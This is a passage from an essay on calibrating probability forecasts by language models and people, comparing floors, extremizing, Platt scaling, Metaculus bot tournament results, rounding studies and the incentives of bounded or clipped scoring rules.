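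The other example is less convincing. The question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would have a higher total return after a month. The model estimated that such indexes had risen in about 61% of months, and its forecast went from 62% at first to 60% at the end. The index did rise, but a single rise can't show that 60% was too low, especially when 60% is almost exactly the historical frequency. Extremizing would have raised the forecast to 67%, which is more confident than the history supports.

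A 1% floor would not change the swimming forecast, because 97% is inside the permitted range. A 5% floor like Mantic's would lower the forecast by another two points, partly for the same unknowns that o3 had already allowed for. The model's allowance also has an advantage over a fixed floor, because it varies with the case. A record is more likely to be broken during the Olympics than in a month without a major meet, but a fixed floor is the same for both.

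But a model can only allow for the risks it identifies. If o3 had misread the question, or had mistaken a different swimmer's record for Cielo's, its one-point discount for a late training session in Paris would not have protected against the error. The argument from model error is mostly about such mistakes, so the model's hedging doesn't make a floor redundant. Extremizing also removes the model's allowance along with any excess caution. With a slope of √3, every original forecast below 6.6% or above 93.4% moves outside the 1% to 99% range, so a floor that rarely affected the original forecasts would affect many of the extremized ones.

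### Why an average should be more extreme

A separate case for extremizing does not depend on hedging. It comes from research on groups of human forecasters, including two 2014 papers, one led by Jonathan Baron and the other by Ville Satopää. The average of several forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, even if each forecaster is well calibrated.

One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. A forecaster who should say 95% can be at most five points too high but can easily be 45 points too low. Murphy gives an example from a system that runs the same model five times and records 50% for any run that crashes. If four runs give 95% and one crashes, the average is 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 91%, which is closer but still too low.

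The other reason is that forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and two people each find independent evidence that favours it by two to one. Each correctly forecasts 67%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at four to one, or 80%, but the average of the two forecasts is 67%. Doubling the log-odds of that average gives 80%.

The general formula averages the log-odds of n forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor d:

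log-odds of the pooled forecast = d · (1/n) · Σ log-odds(pᵢ).

The factor d should be 1 if the forecasters all have the same evidence and n if their evidence is entirely separate. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents run the same model and can find the same articles, so they share a lot of evidence, but each chooses its own searches. The right factor for them is presumably well below 10, but this reasoning doesn't determine how far below. Alur and colleagues took √3 from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on pooling experts' forecasts. They preferred a value fixed in advance because one tuned to their own test questions might have fitted the quirks of those questions.

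Alur and colleagues also show that this formula is a form of Platt scaling. A common way to write extremizing is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

and a few lines of algebra turn this into σ(a · log-odds of p), which is Platt scaling with slope a and no added constant. The pooled version amounts to taking the geometric mean of the forecasts and then applying Platt scaling with slope d. The AIA Forecaster uses plain Platt scaling because it needs only one number as input, so it works on the supervisor's revised forecast as well as on an average.

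Leaving out the constant has a cost, because it treats 50% as the starting point for every question. Suppose instead that the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they should say 36%. Extremizing away from 50% moves the forecast the wrong way, from 20% down to 8%. The right formula pushes forecasts away from the base rate. If b is the log-odds of the base rate and x is the average log-odds of the forecasts, the pooled log-odds should be

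b + d(x − b) = d·x + (1 − d)·b.

The second term is the constant that Platt scaling can add. A single constant is enough if all the questions have similar base rates, but those on ForecastBench don't. Murphy gives base rates of 42% for questions from an economic database, 58% for share prices, and 1% for whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%.

### What the correction gained

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on the 498 questions. One alternative, isotonic regression, can fit any curve that never slopes downward. When they fitted a correction on the benchmark itself, they scored each question with a version fitted to all the other questions.

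| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the fixed slope lowered the Brier score by 0.0064, or nearly 6%. Scaling fitted to an older set of forecasting questions kept a little over half of that gain. The fixed slope's effect may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because its score of 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, and the supervisor had already reached 0.1125 before any scaling. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's work, scaling accounts for 0.0049 of the improvement.

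Most of the improvement came from middling forecasts, with the largest gains on forecasts of 60% to 80%, followed by 20% to 40%. This is because, if the extremized forecast is exactly right, the Brier score improves on average by the square of the distance the forecast moved. With a slope of √3, that distance is greatest for forecasts near 24% and 76%, and it shrinks to almost nothing near 0% and 100%.

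| Original forecast | After extremizing | Average Brier gain if the new forecast is right | Extremizing worsens the log score if such events happen more often than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 33.1% | 0.0047 | 36.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.0137 | 13.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.0061 | 5.2% |
| 3% | 0.24% | 0.0008 | 1.1% |

So the benchmark gives good evidence about forecasts of 20% or 30%, but hardly any about forecasts of 3%. Turning 3% into 0.24% is an extrapolation, because the formula applies the slope that works in the middle to every forecast. As the previous section showed with an imaginary model, a forecaster can be too cautious in the middle and too confident at the ends. In that case, the extrapolation makes the forecasts at the ends worse, and a low Brier score won't reveal the harm.

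The results also leave it unclear whether language models hedge more than people do. Alur and colleagues tried a range of slopes on the superforecasters' median forecasts, and a slope of 1.72, almost exactly √3, scored best. The superforecasters had no equivalent of o3's training with human feedback. Their forecasts probably needed extremizing because each median combined about eight people with different evidence. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27. The higher slope may reflect extra caution in the model, but pooling alone could account for much of the benefit of extremizing.

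### A floor after extremizing

A system can use both a slope above 1 and a floor. Extremizing raises the swimming forecast from 97% to 99.76%, and a 1% floor then lowers it to 99%. If the record survives, the floor raises the Brier penalty from about 0.000006 to 0.0001. A 1% floor can never add more than 0.0001 to the penalty for a correct forecast, because the total penalty for a correct forecast of 99% is 0.01 squared.

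The floor improves the Brier score if more than 0.62% of such forecasts fail. This threshold is the midpoint between the stated risks of 0.24% and 1%.

Even if the floor had changed every forecast in the test, and every one had been correct, it would have worsened the average Brier score by 0.0001. Extremizing improved the score by 0.0064. A developer who is convinced that a model hedges too much can therefore extremize, add a 1% floor, and keep at least 98% of the improvement. Users who need to tell 0.2% from 1% would lose more, for the reasons given in the first section.

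A 5% floor is much harder to reconcile with extremizing. It can add up to 0.0025 to the Brier score of a correct forecast. If extremizing multiplies the log odds by √3, the floor affects every forecast that was originally below 15.4% or above 84.6%. On a benchmark with many easy questions, it could undo a good part of the gain from extremizing.

The case for adding a floor is stronger under the log score. If o3 gives an event 3% and the event happens, the log penalty is 3.5 nats. Extremizing raises the penalty to 6.0, and a 1% floor limits it to 4.6. As the last column of the table above shows, extremizing a 3% forecast improves the log score only if such events happen less than 1.1% of the time, which means the original forecast must have been nearly three times too high.

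### One slope for other systems

The AIA Forecaster's developers have since found a case where applying a fixed slope of √3 makes forecasts less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Applying the slope raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Shrinking each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions lowered the score by 0.9%.

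There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that the score of 0.1517 comes from single runs of the model, and the theory of pooling gives no reason to extremize a single run. Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.1417, a much larger improvement than rescaling a single run produced. Another is that GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 did. The two tests differ in the model, the questions and the number of runs, so we can't tell from them which explanation matters more. A slope that suits one system can be wrong for another from the same laboratory.

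Extremizing also made related forecasts less consistent. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of exclusive outcomes were from adding up to 100%, and the slope made these violations 28% worse. In a race between four equal candidates, for example, a slope of √3 turns each 25% chance into 13%, so the total falls to 52%. A floor raises low probabilities, so it can push the total above 100%.

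Murphy tested Platt scaling on a different forecasting agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent's model, he found no statistically clear gain overall. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, showed small improvements of 0.7 to 1.5 points on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100. He also tried a version of Platt scaling with a shared slope and a separate constant for each source of questions, because the forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. The underconfidence is poor evidence that language models hedge, since a simple statistical model made the DBnomics forecasts in his main system.

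Murphy's agent clips each submitted forecast to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if it runs out of steps. These limits apply to each run before pooling and calibration, so they don't guarantee a 2% floor on the final forecast. Some types of ForecastBench question almost never resolve to yes, such as whether armed conflict in a place will spike tenfold. If the answer is no, a 2% forecast on one of these questions adds only 0.0004 to its Brier score, which is easy to overlook in an average.

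Not everyone agrees that models are too cautious. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) describe models' stated probabilities as often overconfident, citing Nel's KalshiBench results among others. Recalibration can still help. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, their Brier score on yes/no questions improved by 0.016.

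Platt scaling can lower a Brier score by shrinking overconfident forecasts as well as by extremizing underconfident ones, so such a gain alone isn't evidence for extremizing. Anyone who wants to use the result against floors needs the fitted slope, which is above 1 for extremizing and below 1 for shrinking, and preferably a count of how often the most extreme forecasts failed.

A dispute from 2024 shows how much this last step can matter. Phan and colleagues claimed that their forecasting system, 539, was more accurate than the crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus. On 177 past questions, the crowd had the better Brier score, 0.0952 to the system's 0.0999, until Platt scaling lowered the system's score to 0.0934. Phan and colleagues did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, which might also have improved, as the superforecasters' did in the AIA tests. Danny Halawi reported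 informally that the result did not hold on a different set of questions, and critics pointed out that the system's searches could have returned articles written after the forecast date.

Leaked information makes a high extremizing slope look better in tests than it would be in live use, because an agent that has retrieved the outcome but forecasts only 90% should be more extreme. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the cutoff. Removing every response flagged by their automated check changed the Brier score without Platt scaling only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain from Platt scaling, although the researchers did not repeat this check with the scaling applied.

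A single slope below 1 can also damage good forecasts. Suppose a developer fits a slope of 0.6 because a model is overconfident about politics. The same slope would turn a well-founded 1% forecast about a chess rating into 6%. Clipping has an advantage over shrinking here, because a 1% floor would leave that forecast unchanged.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting separate Platt corrections to clusters of similar cases, because a single global correction can work poorly for cases far from the average. In forecasting, that could mean one slope for elections and another for sports records. Each cluster would need enough resolved questions of its own, which are hardest to get for rare events.

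Other corrections use the content of the question. Dai and colleagues trained a language model with only a billion parameters to read each question and the original forecast, then adjust the forecast. It generally did better than Platt scaling and similar methods. Yuan and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to compare forecasts on related questions and the reasoning behind them. It lowered GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. A model that can read the reasoning has some chance of distinguishing a 97% forecast based on a 14-year-old record from one based on a misread question, which a slope or a floor has to treat the same.

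## Caps and rounding in forecasting tournaments

Developers who enter bots in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments choose whether to cap the bots' forecasts, so the results give a rough test of whether a cap helps. Among the prize winners of the Fall 2025 tournament, bots with caps did much better than bots without them, but the difference disappeared in the next tournament. In a much larger test, researchers rounded human forecasts to coarser scales and rescored them.

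### The peer score and the platform's limits

Metaculus ranks bots by their peer scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score on a question as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If forecaster i gave probability pᵢ to what happened, and n people or bots made forecasts, then

peer score of i = 100 · [ln pᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ ln pⱼ],

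where the sum runs over all the other forecasters. This compares the forecast with the geometric mean of the others. A bot that gave 80% to the right answer, when the geometric mean of its rivals was 60%, gets 100 · ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. The scores on each question add up to zero. The bot tournaments use a "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes, and rank bots by their total over all questions.

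Metaculus already limits every bot to probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The worst possible peer score is therefore −691, for a bot that gives 0.1% to the right answer when all the others give it 99.9%. For forecasts of quantities, Metaculus uses a form of mixing: it adds a thin uniform layer to every predicted distribution, so that no outcome within the question's range has a density below 0.01. These limits are loose compared with a 1% floor, which suits Metaculus's aim of forecasting rare events with large consequences. It prefers log scores for the same reason.

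The rules for numeric forecasts have become stricter. Metaculus capped the probability that a bot can put in any one bin of a numeric forecast at 0.2, to match the limit for people. Some developers had found that their bots could gain points on questions about whole numbers by giving no probability to the decimals in between. Metaculus converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. If a bot's forecast is rejected and it sends no other, it scores zero on the question instead of taking a huge loss.

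A bot with its own 1% floor scores 0.9 points less than it would have with a forecast of 99.9% when that forecast would have been right, and 230 points more when it would have been wrong. About 56% of the questions that counted in the Spring 2026 tournament, or roughly 166 of 297, were yes/no questions. Even if a bot would otherwise have forecast 0.1% or 99.9% on every one of them and been right every time, the floor would have lowered its score by only about 150 points over the season, less than the 230 points saved by preventing a single wrong forecast at that confidence.

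### A strong correlation in Fall 2025

Thirty-nine developers, 29 of whom had won prizes, answered the Fall 2025 survey described in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026). Metaculus reports that 38% of the winners capped their forecasts. Among winners, capping correlated with score more strongly than any other feature did (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). In the top 15, 47% used a cap, compared with 29% of the lower half.

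Metaculus suggests that one very confident error, caused by a misread question, a hallucination or stale news, can erase a season of gains, whereas an extreme forecast that turns out right earns little extra. The small reward follows directly from the log score, but the claim about losing a season of gains is true of middling bots and not of the best ones. A bot that averages 2 points per question over 297 questions has 594 points, and could lose them all on one question. The top ten bots in Spring 2026 finished with between 3,750 and 5,442 points, so even the worst possible result on one question would have left them with most of their gains. A 1% floor would have reduced the 691-point loss by only 230 points.

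The percentages represent 7 of the top 15 winners and 4 of the other 14, which are very small groups. If capping were unrelated to rank, a split at least this favourable to the top group would occur about 27% of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence because it uses the scores themselves instead of dividing the winners into two groups.

But the correlation seems too strong for caps alone to explain. With 38% of winners capping, a correlation of 0.48 means their average score was about one standard deviation above that of the other winners. If the standard deviation was 5 points per question, a 1% floor could explain that gap only if it had stopped each capped bot from making six or seven wrong forecasts of 99.9% over 297 questions. Bots that prone to such errors would be unlikely to win prizes. Developers who add a cap may also score higher because they are more careful in other ways,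 such as checking that their bots interpret the questions correctly.

Developers also tend to describe blunders that a cap would not prevent. One open-source bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers Spring 2026*, another developer reports losing 90 points by not telling the bot to assume that the event had not happened yet. If that loss came from one question, the bot gave the right answer about 41% as much probability as its rivals did. If the rivals were at 80%, the bot was at about 33%, which a 1% or 5% floor would leave unchanged.

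### No correlation in Spring 2026

Metaculus reports that capping had a correlation of −0.03 with average score (p = 0.85) among 41 bots in the Spring 2026 survey. Several other results from the fall also shrank or changed sign.

| Feature | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
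| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Testing against the human crowd's forecasts | −0.32 (winners only) | +0.17 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

This pattern suggests that chance played a large part. Metaculus highlighted capping because it was the strongest of the features it examined among winners, and the strongest of many noisy results usually weakens when measured again. The spring analysis corrected for testing many features, but the fall figure is uncorrected. The correction ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The spring analysis tested 33 features and found four with p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two. None of the four remained significant after the correction. If the fall's p-value of 0.005 had been the lowest of 33, the first step of the correction would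 have raised it to 0.165.

The samples are too small to rule out a real but modest effect. A correlation of 0.48 among 29 winners has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.72, and a correlation of −0.03 among 41 bots has an interval of about −0.33 to 0.28. A true correlation of 0.2 lies within both intervals. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the spring figure includes bots that won nothing.

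Self-selection is a more serious problem for the spring survey than for the fall comparison among winners. Developers had to answer the spring survey to collect a prize, so 30 of the 37 winning developers answered, compared with 18 of the other 96. If developers whose capped bots did badly were especially unlikely to answer, the survey would make caps look better than they are. Comparing only winners reduces this problem but leaves out any bot that lost its prize to one terrible forecast, and a cap would have helped those bots most.

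Better models might also have made caps less useful. The top bots almost closed their gap with the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and a cap has less to correct when a model makes fewer confident mistakes. Developers' comments are mixed. One let a bot forecast as low as 0.1% and as high as 99.9% and thought it made little difference. Another wrote that many bots would benefit from a cap, and a third blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. Metaculus could test whether better models made caps less useful by counting how many forecasts near the platform's limits were wrong in each season.

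I think chance is the most likely explanation, because so many of the fall results weakened together. Improvements in the models can't easily explain why calculating base rates stopped correlating with success. In any case, the surveys were not well suited to measuring a cap's effect. They asked whether a bot had a maximum and minimum, but the analysis treats a bot that stops at 0.5% the same as one that stops at 10%. Preventing one blunder adds less than 0.8 points per question over a whole season, while the confidence intervals for the top ten bots' averages were about 8.5 points wide.

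Survey correlations can have the wrong sign. In the spring, bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse than those that did not (r = −0.19, p = 0.24). But when Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 and compared the average with single runs on the same questions, averaging clearly helped.

The same caution applies to extremizing, which went with lower scores in the spring (r = −0.30, p = 0.055, or 0.365 after correction for 33 tests). One developer tried extremizing and removed it, and another abandoned both extremizing and hedging halfway through the season because they seemed to distort the original forecasts. A third finished 20th in the fall with a simple bot, added extremizing along with several other features, and fell to about 63rd. That developer also made the bot refuse to forecast when it had too little research, which probably lowered its score, so extremizing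 may not have caused the drop. Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores in two earlier tournaments, so the problem may be a badly chosen slope.

### Scoring the same forecasts with and without a cap

A randomized trial would separate the effect of a cap from the skill of the developer who chose it. For each question, a bot could randomly submit either its original forecast or a capped version. Any systematic difference in score would then come from the cap.

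A better test is to score every forecast with and without the floor. The rivals' forecasts are the same in both cases, so they cancel out, and raising the probability of the right answer from p to f changes the score by 100 · ln(f/p) points. Someone with the original forecasts could try floors of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% in an afternoon and see how many points each would have gained or lost. Randomization would still be useful for testing whether developers or models behave differently when they are told that a cap will be applied.

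The surveys contain no such comparison. The closest one for an AI system is the Mantic test described earlier, which had too few questions to show much. Metaculus has forecasts from 173 bots in its spring tournament, but they cover the same few hundred questions, so the bots would make many of the same blunders. A wrongly resolved question would also look like a shared blunder, so a careful test would check the recorded outcomes of the questions where the cap improved scores most.

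The same method could test other kinds of limits. One developer in the spring survey gave the model a base rate for each type of question and limited how far its forecast could move from that rate. Such a limit could stop a model from giving 60% to something that almost never happens, which a 1% floor cannot do. It could also stop the model from moving far enough in an unusual case. Scoring the forecasts with and without the limit would show which happened more often.

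### Rounding 888,328 human forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) scored the same forecasts before and after making them less precise. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data included 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

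Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he found encouraging. To prevent such misunderstandings, US intelligence agencies now have a standard seven-step scale that matches phrases to ranges of probability. "Remote" means 1–5%, "even chance" means 45–55%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. The scale has no phrase for anything below 1% or above 99%, so it sets a 1% floor on stated uncertainty.

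Friedman and colleagues moved each forecast to the middle of its range, so everything from 45% to 55% became 50%. They counted forecasts of 0% as "remote" and forecasts of 100% as "almost certain". They also tried seven ranges of equal width, three ranges for low, moderate and high confidence, and two ranges for phrases such as "we assess", which mean little more than "probably true".

| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase on the US intelligence scale | Increase with seven equal ranges | Increase with three ranges | Increase with two ranges |
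| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding to the official scale reduces most forecasters' accuracy very little, but it affects superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, considerably more. The percentages exaggerate the loss because Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage change on each question and then averaged those changes. If a superforecaster gives 1% to something that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 3% raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.0009, which is an 800% increase but a difference of only 0.0008. Superforecasters have many near-zero scores like this, so a few easy questions can dominate their average. Their median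 increase on the official scale was 1.7%.

Much of the superforecasters' loss came from forecasts near 0% and 100%. The official scale's ranges are narrower than the seven equal ranges at the ends, and wider between the ends and the middle. Switching from equal ranges to the official scale cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. Friedman and colleagues also measured how rounding to the seven equal ranges affected scores in each part of the probability scale. The table gives the median change, and a negative number means rounding improved the score.

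| Original forecast | All forecasters, Brier score | All forecasters, log score | Superforecasters, Brier score | Superforecasters, log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–14% or 86–100% | −0.5% | −7.5% | +32.2% | +55.0% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | +3.7% | +3.7% | +12.1% | +9.4% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | +2.2% | +1.7% | +4.1% | +3.1% |
| 43–56% | +1.1% | +0.8% | +1.0% | +0.7% |

Across all forecasters, rounding made predictions worse except at the ends of the probability scale. There, the typical log score improved by 7.5% and the average log score by 1.1%, though the average Brier score got 3.4% worse. Many people's most confident forecasts were evidently too confident. Superforecasters' confidence was justified, and moving their forecasts toward the middle made them worse under both scores.

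The improvement in the log score is more striking because the study had already applied a 1% floor. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data, and Friedman and colleagues changed them to 1% and 99% to avoid infinite penalties. Rounding then moved every forecast in the lowest range to about 7%. By the formula in the first section, raising a forecast from 1% to 7% improves the expected log score only if the events given 1% happen more than about 3.2% of the time.

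### What rounding can say about clipping

Rounding affects the most extreme forecasts much as clipping does, but it also changes less extreme ones. On the official scale, rounding raises a forecast of 0% to about 3%, as a 3% floor would. It also lowers 4% to 3% and 54% to 50%, while a floor would change neither. Rounding therefore discards much more information, so the losses in the tables are probably larger than those from a floor with the same endpoints.

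The maximum score increases given in the previous section provide a better estimate. A 1% floor can add at most about 0.1% of the superforecasters' average Brier score to the score of a correct forecast, and a 5% floor can add at most 2.7%. By this measure, a 1% floor would barely affect even the best human forecasters' scores. A 5% floor could noticeably worsen their scores if many of their forecasts were near 0% or 100%.

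The rounding study can't show whether a 1% floor would have helped, because its narrowest ranges group 0.1%, 1% and 3% together. The log scores can't either, because they include the floor from the start. A direct test would change only the forecasts below 1% or above 99% and compare the results separately for ordinary forecasters and superforecasters.

The contrast between those two groups still matters for AI, because the better a forecaster is near 0% and 100%, the less a limit has to correct and the more information it removes. KalshiBench and Prophet Arena reported such different results for AI systems' most confident forecasts that a developer would need to check the particular system's forecasts in that range.

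Equal probability ranges are a poor tool for checking how precise forecasts are near a floor. Friedman and colleagues estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 such ranges, but the lowest of 11 spans 0% to 9%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a method that can work in log-odds instead. It alters the forecasts by increasing amounts, for example by rounding them more coarsely, until their score becomes significantly worse. In log-odds, moving from 0.1% to 1% is as large a change as moving from 50% to 91%, so the method can test for precision in the range where a floor applies.

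## How limits in a scoring rule change what forecasters report

Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts that people had already made, so nobody could adapt to the coarser scale. A forecaster who knows the scoring rule in advance can adapt to it, and training adapts a language model to whatever score its developers choose. Under some limits, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, while other limits that look almost identical reward false certainty.

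### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Even the plain log score stops rewarding honesty if some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* works through a simple case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the record is wrong for a random share η of questions. If an event has a true probability of p, the record shows "yes" with probability

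A(p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

A forecaster who reports p has an expected log penalty of 1/2 + η. Clipping at a level t changes this to

1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). The gain from clipping at that level is 2η − ln(1 + 2η).

The formula for t has a simple explanation. Clipping assigns the same number, t, to every event with a true probability between 0 and t. The best single number for a group of events is the fraction recorded as "yes". The true probabilities in this group average t/2, so t must equal A(t/2), which gives the same formula.

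If true probabilities are evenly spread from 0 to 100% and 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best clipping level is 3.8%, which lowers the average log loss by only about 0.0008 nats per question. The gain is small because clipping at 3.8% changes the forecast on only one question in 13, usually by very little. The gain is much larger when many questions are nearly certain, such as when 30 teams compete for one title. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, its recorded outcome is "yes" about 2.1% of the time. Reporting 0.1% then gives an average log loss of 0.146 nats, and a 1% floor lowers it to 0.106. That reduction is about 50 times the average gain in the evenly spread case.

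Clipping only approximates the best policy. Under any proper score, a forecaster does best by reporting A(p), the probability that the outcome will be recorded as "yes". A(p) is a weighted average of p and 50%, with a weight of 2η on 50%, so it pulls every forecast toward 50% and never falls below η. In the evenly spread case with 2% errors, reporting A(p) instead of p lowers the expected log loss by 0.0014 nats per question, and the best clip achieves a little over half of that reduction. Under the Brier score, reporting p honestly raises the expected score by at most η², or 0.0004, compared with reporting A(p), so forecasters have little reason to adjust.

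An error rate of 2% is realistic. The paper cites rates of 1–5% for a system that resolves questions by automated web search, and notes that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. But the error rate probably differs between questions. A resolver is unlikely to record a magnitude 9.3 earthquake that never happened, and much more likely to misjudge an ambiguously worded question. If near-certain questions have fewer errors, their floor should be lower.

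Reporting A(p) also means predicting how the outcome will be recorded rather than whether the event will happen, so someone deciding whether to prepare for a 0.1% risk would see a forecast of 2.1%.

### Clipped reports and capped penalties

A contest organiser can avoid infinite log penalties by clipping the reported probabilities before scoring them or by capping the penalties. With a 1% limit, the worst possible penalty is 4.6 nats under both methods, but forecasters face different incentives.

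If the organiser clips reports to between 1% and 99% before scoring them, forecasters whose probabilities fall within that range still expect to score best by reporting them honestly. But reports of 0%, 0.1% and 0.5% all get the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to choose carefully among them. The lowest figures in the original reports may therefore not reflect what forecasters believed.

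Capping the penalty can reward forecasters for claiming certainty they don't have. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) defines a "cut-off log loss", which is the smaller of the usual log penalty and −ln ε. Suppose that ε is 1% and an event has a true chance of 2%. A forecaster who reports 2% receives an average penalty of 0.098 nats. A forecaster who reports zero receives no penalty if the event doesn't happen and 4.6 nats if it does, for a lower average of 0.092.

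This holds for every true probability below about 2.7%, or roughly e times the limit. A cap meant to reduce the penalty for overconfidence therefore encourages forecasters to be overconfident.

Gressmann and colleagues also consider mixing each prediction with a uniform distribution, which similarly limits the log penalty. They prefer to treat the mixing as a change to the forecast rather than to the score, because the modified score is "no longer proper". A forecaster who knows that the organiser will mix in a 2% uniform share can report a more extreme number, so that the mixing brings it back to their true belief.

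| True probability | Best report if the organiser clips reports at 1% | Best report if the organiser caps the penalty at 4.6 nats | Best report if the score mixes in a 2% uniform share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Anything up to 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | Anything up to 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 1.02% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.08% |

These differences cause problems when somebody optimises against the score, but they matter much less when the forecasters did not know about the limit. Gressmann and colleagues prove that, for a given set of predictions, the cut-off loss and the mixture loss differ only by an amount about the size of ε.

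Mixing inside the score is the right choice in one situation, when the organiser knows what percentage of recorded outcomes are wrong and the errors are independent of the question. If 1% are wrong, mixing a 2% uniform share into each report turns an honest forecast into exactly the probability that the record will show "yes". Forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting honestly again, and readers can still use the original forecasts.

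### Bounded proper scores

A score can have a finite worst penalty without rewarding false certainty. The Brier score is the familiar example, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a whole family of such scores. They add up the regret from decisions at every threshold c, as in the first section, and give each threshold the weight

c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 1 weights all thresholds equally and gives half the usual Brier score. As both approach zero, the weights approach those of the log score, 1/(c(1 − c)). Whenever α and β are both above zero, the worst penalty is finite and the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report gets the best expected score.

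Setting both to 1/2, for example, gives a score between Brier and log, with a worst penalty of π/2, or about 1.57. If the true probability is 0.1%, reporting 1% instead raises the expected penalty by about 0.0005. As a share of the worst penalty, that increase is four times as large as under the Brier score. An organiser can therefore put more weight on small probabilities without infinite penalties.

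A scoring rule can penalise errors in one direction more than the other. The paper tests a score with α = 2 and β = 4, which puts the most weight on thresholds near 25%. With these values, a wrong forecast of 0% is penalised twice as much as a wrong forecast of 100%, even though the paper presents scores with α below β as a way to emphasise overconfident predictions of success. Anyone choosing such a score should therefore check the penalties at both extremes first.

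A weakness of bounded scores is that they penalize small errors near 0% and 100% very little. Under the Brier score, reporting 0% for an event with a true chance of 2% raises the expected penalty by only 0.0004 compared with reporting 2%. A forecaster who would need an hour of research to tell 0% from 2% may reasonably skip the research.

The log score has the opposite problem because a few forecasts can dominate the result. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent running on Gemma 4 31B worked through 201 simulated customer-service tasks and gave its probability of success at each step. Its answers clustered at 90%, 95% and 100%. With reports clipped at one in a million, its log score was 5.66 nats worse than the score from always reporting the average success rate.

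A forecast of 95% can lose at most 3.0 nats, so most of the gap must have come from forecasts at or very near 100% on tasks that failed. A 1% floor would have capped each penalty at 4.6 nats and kept the gap below that. The agent was badly overconfident in any case, but the size of the reported gap depends heavily on the clipping level.

### Prizes for finishing first

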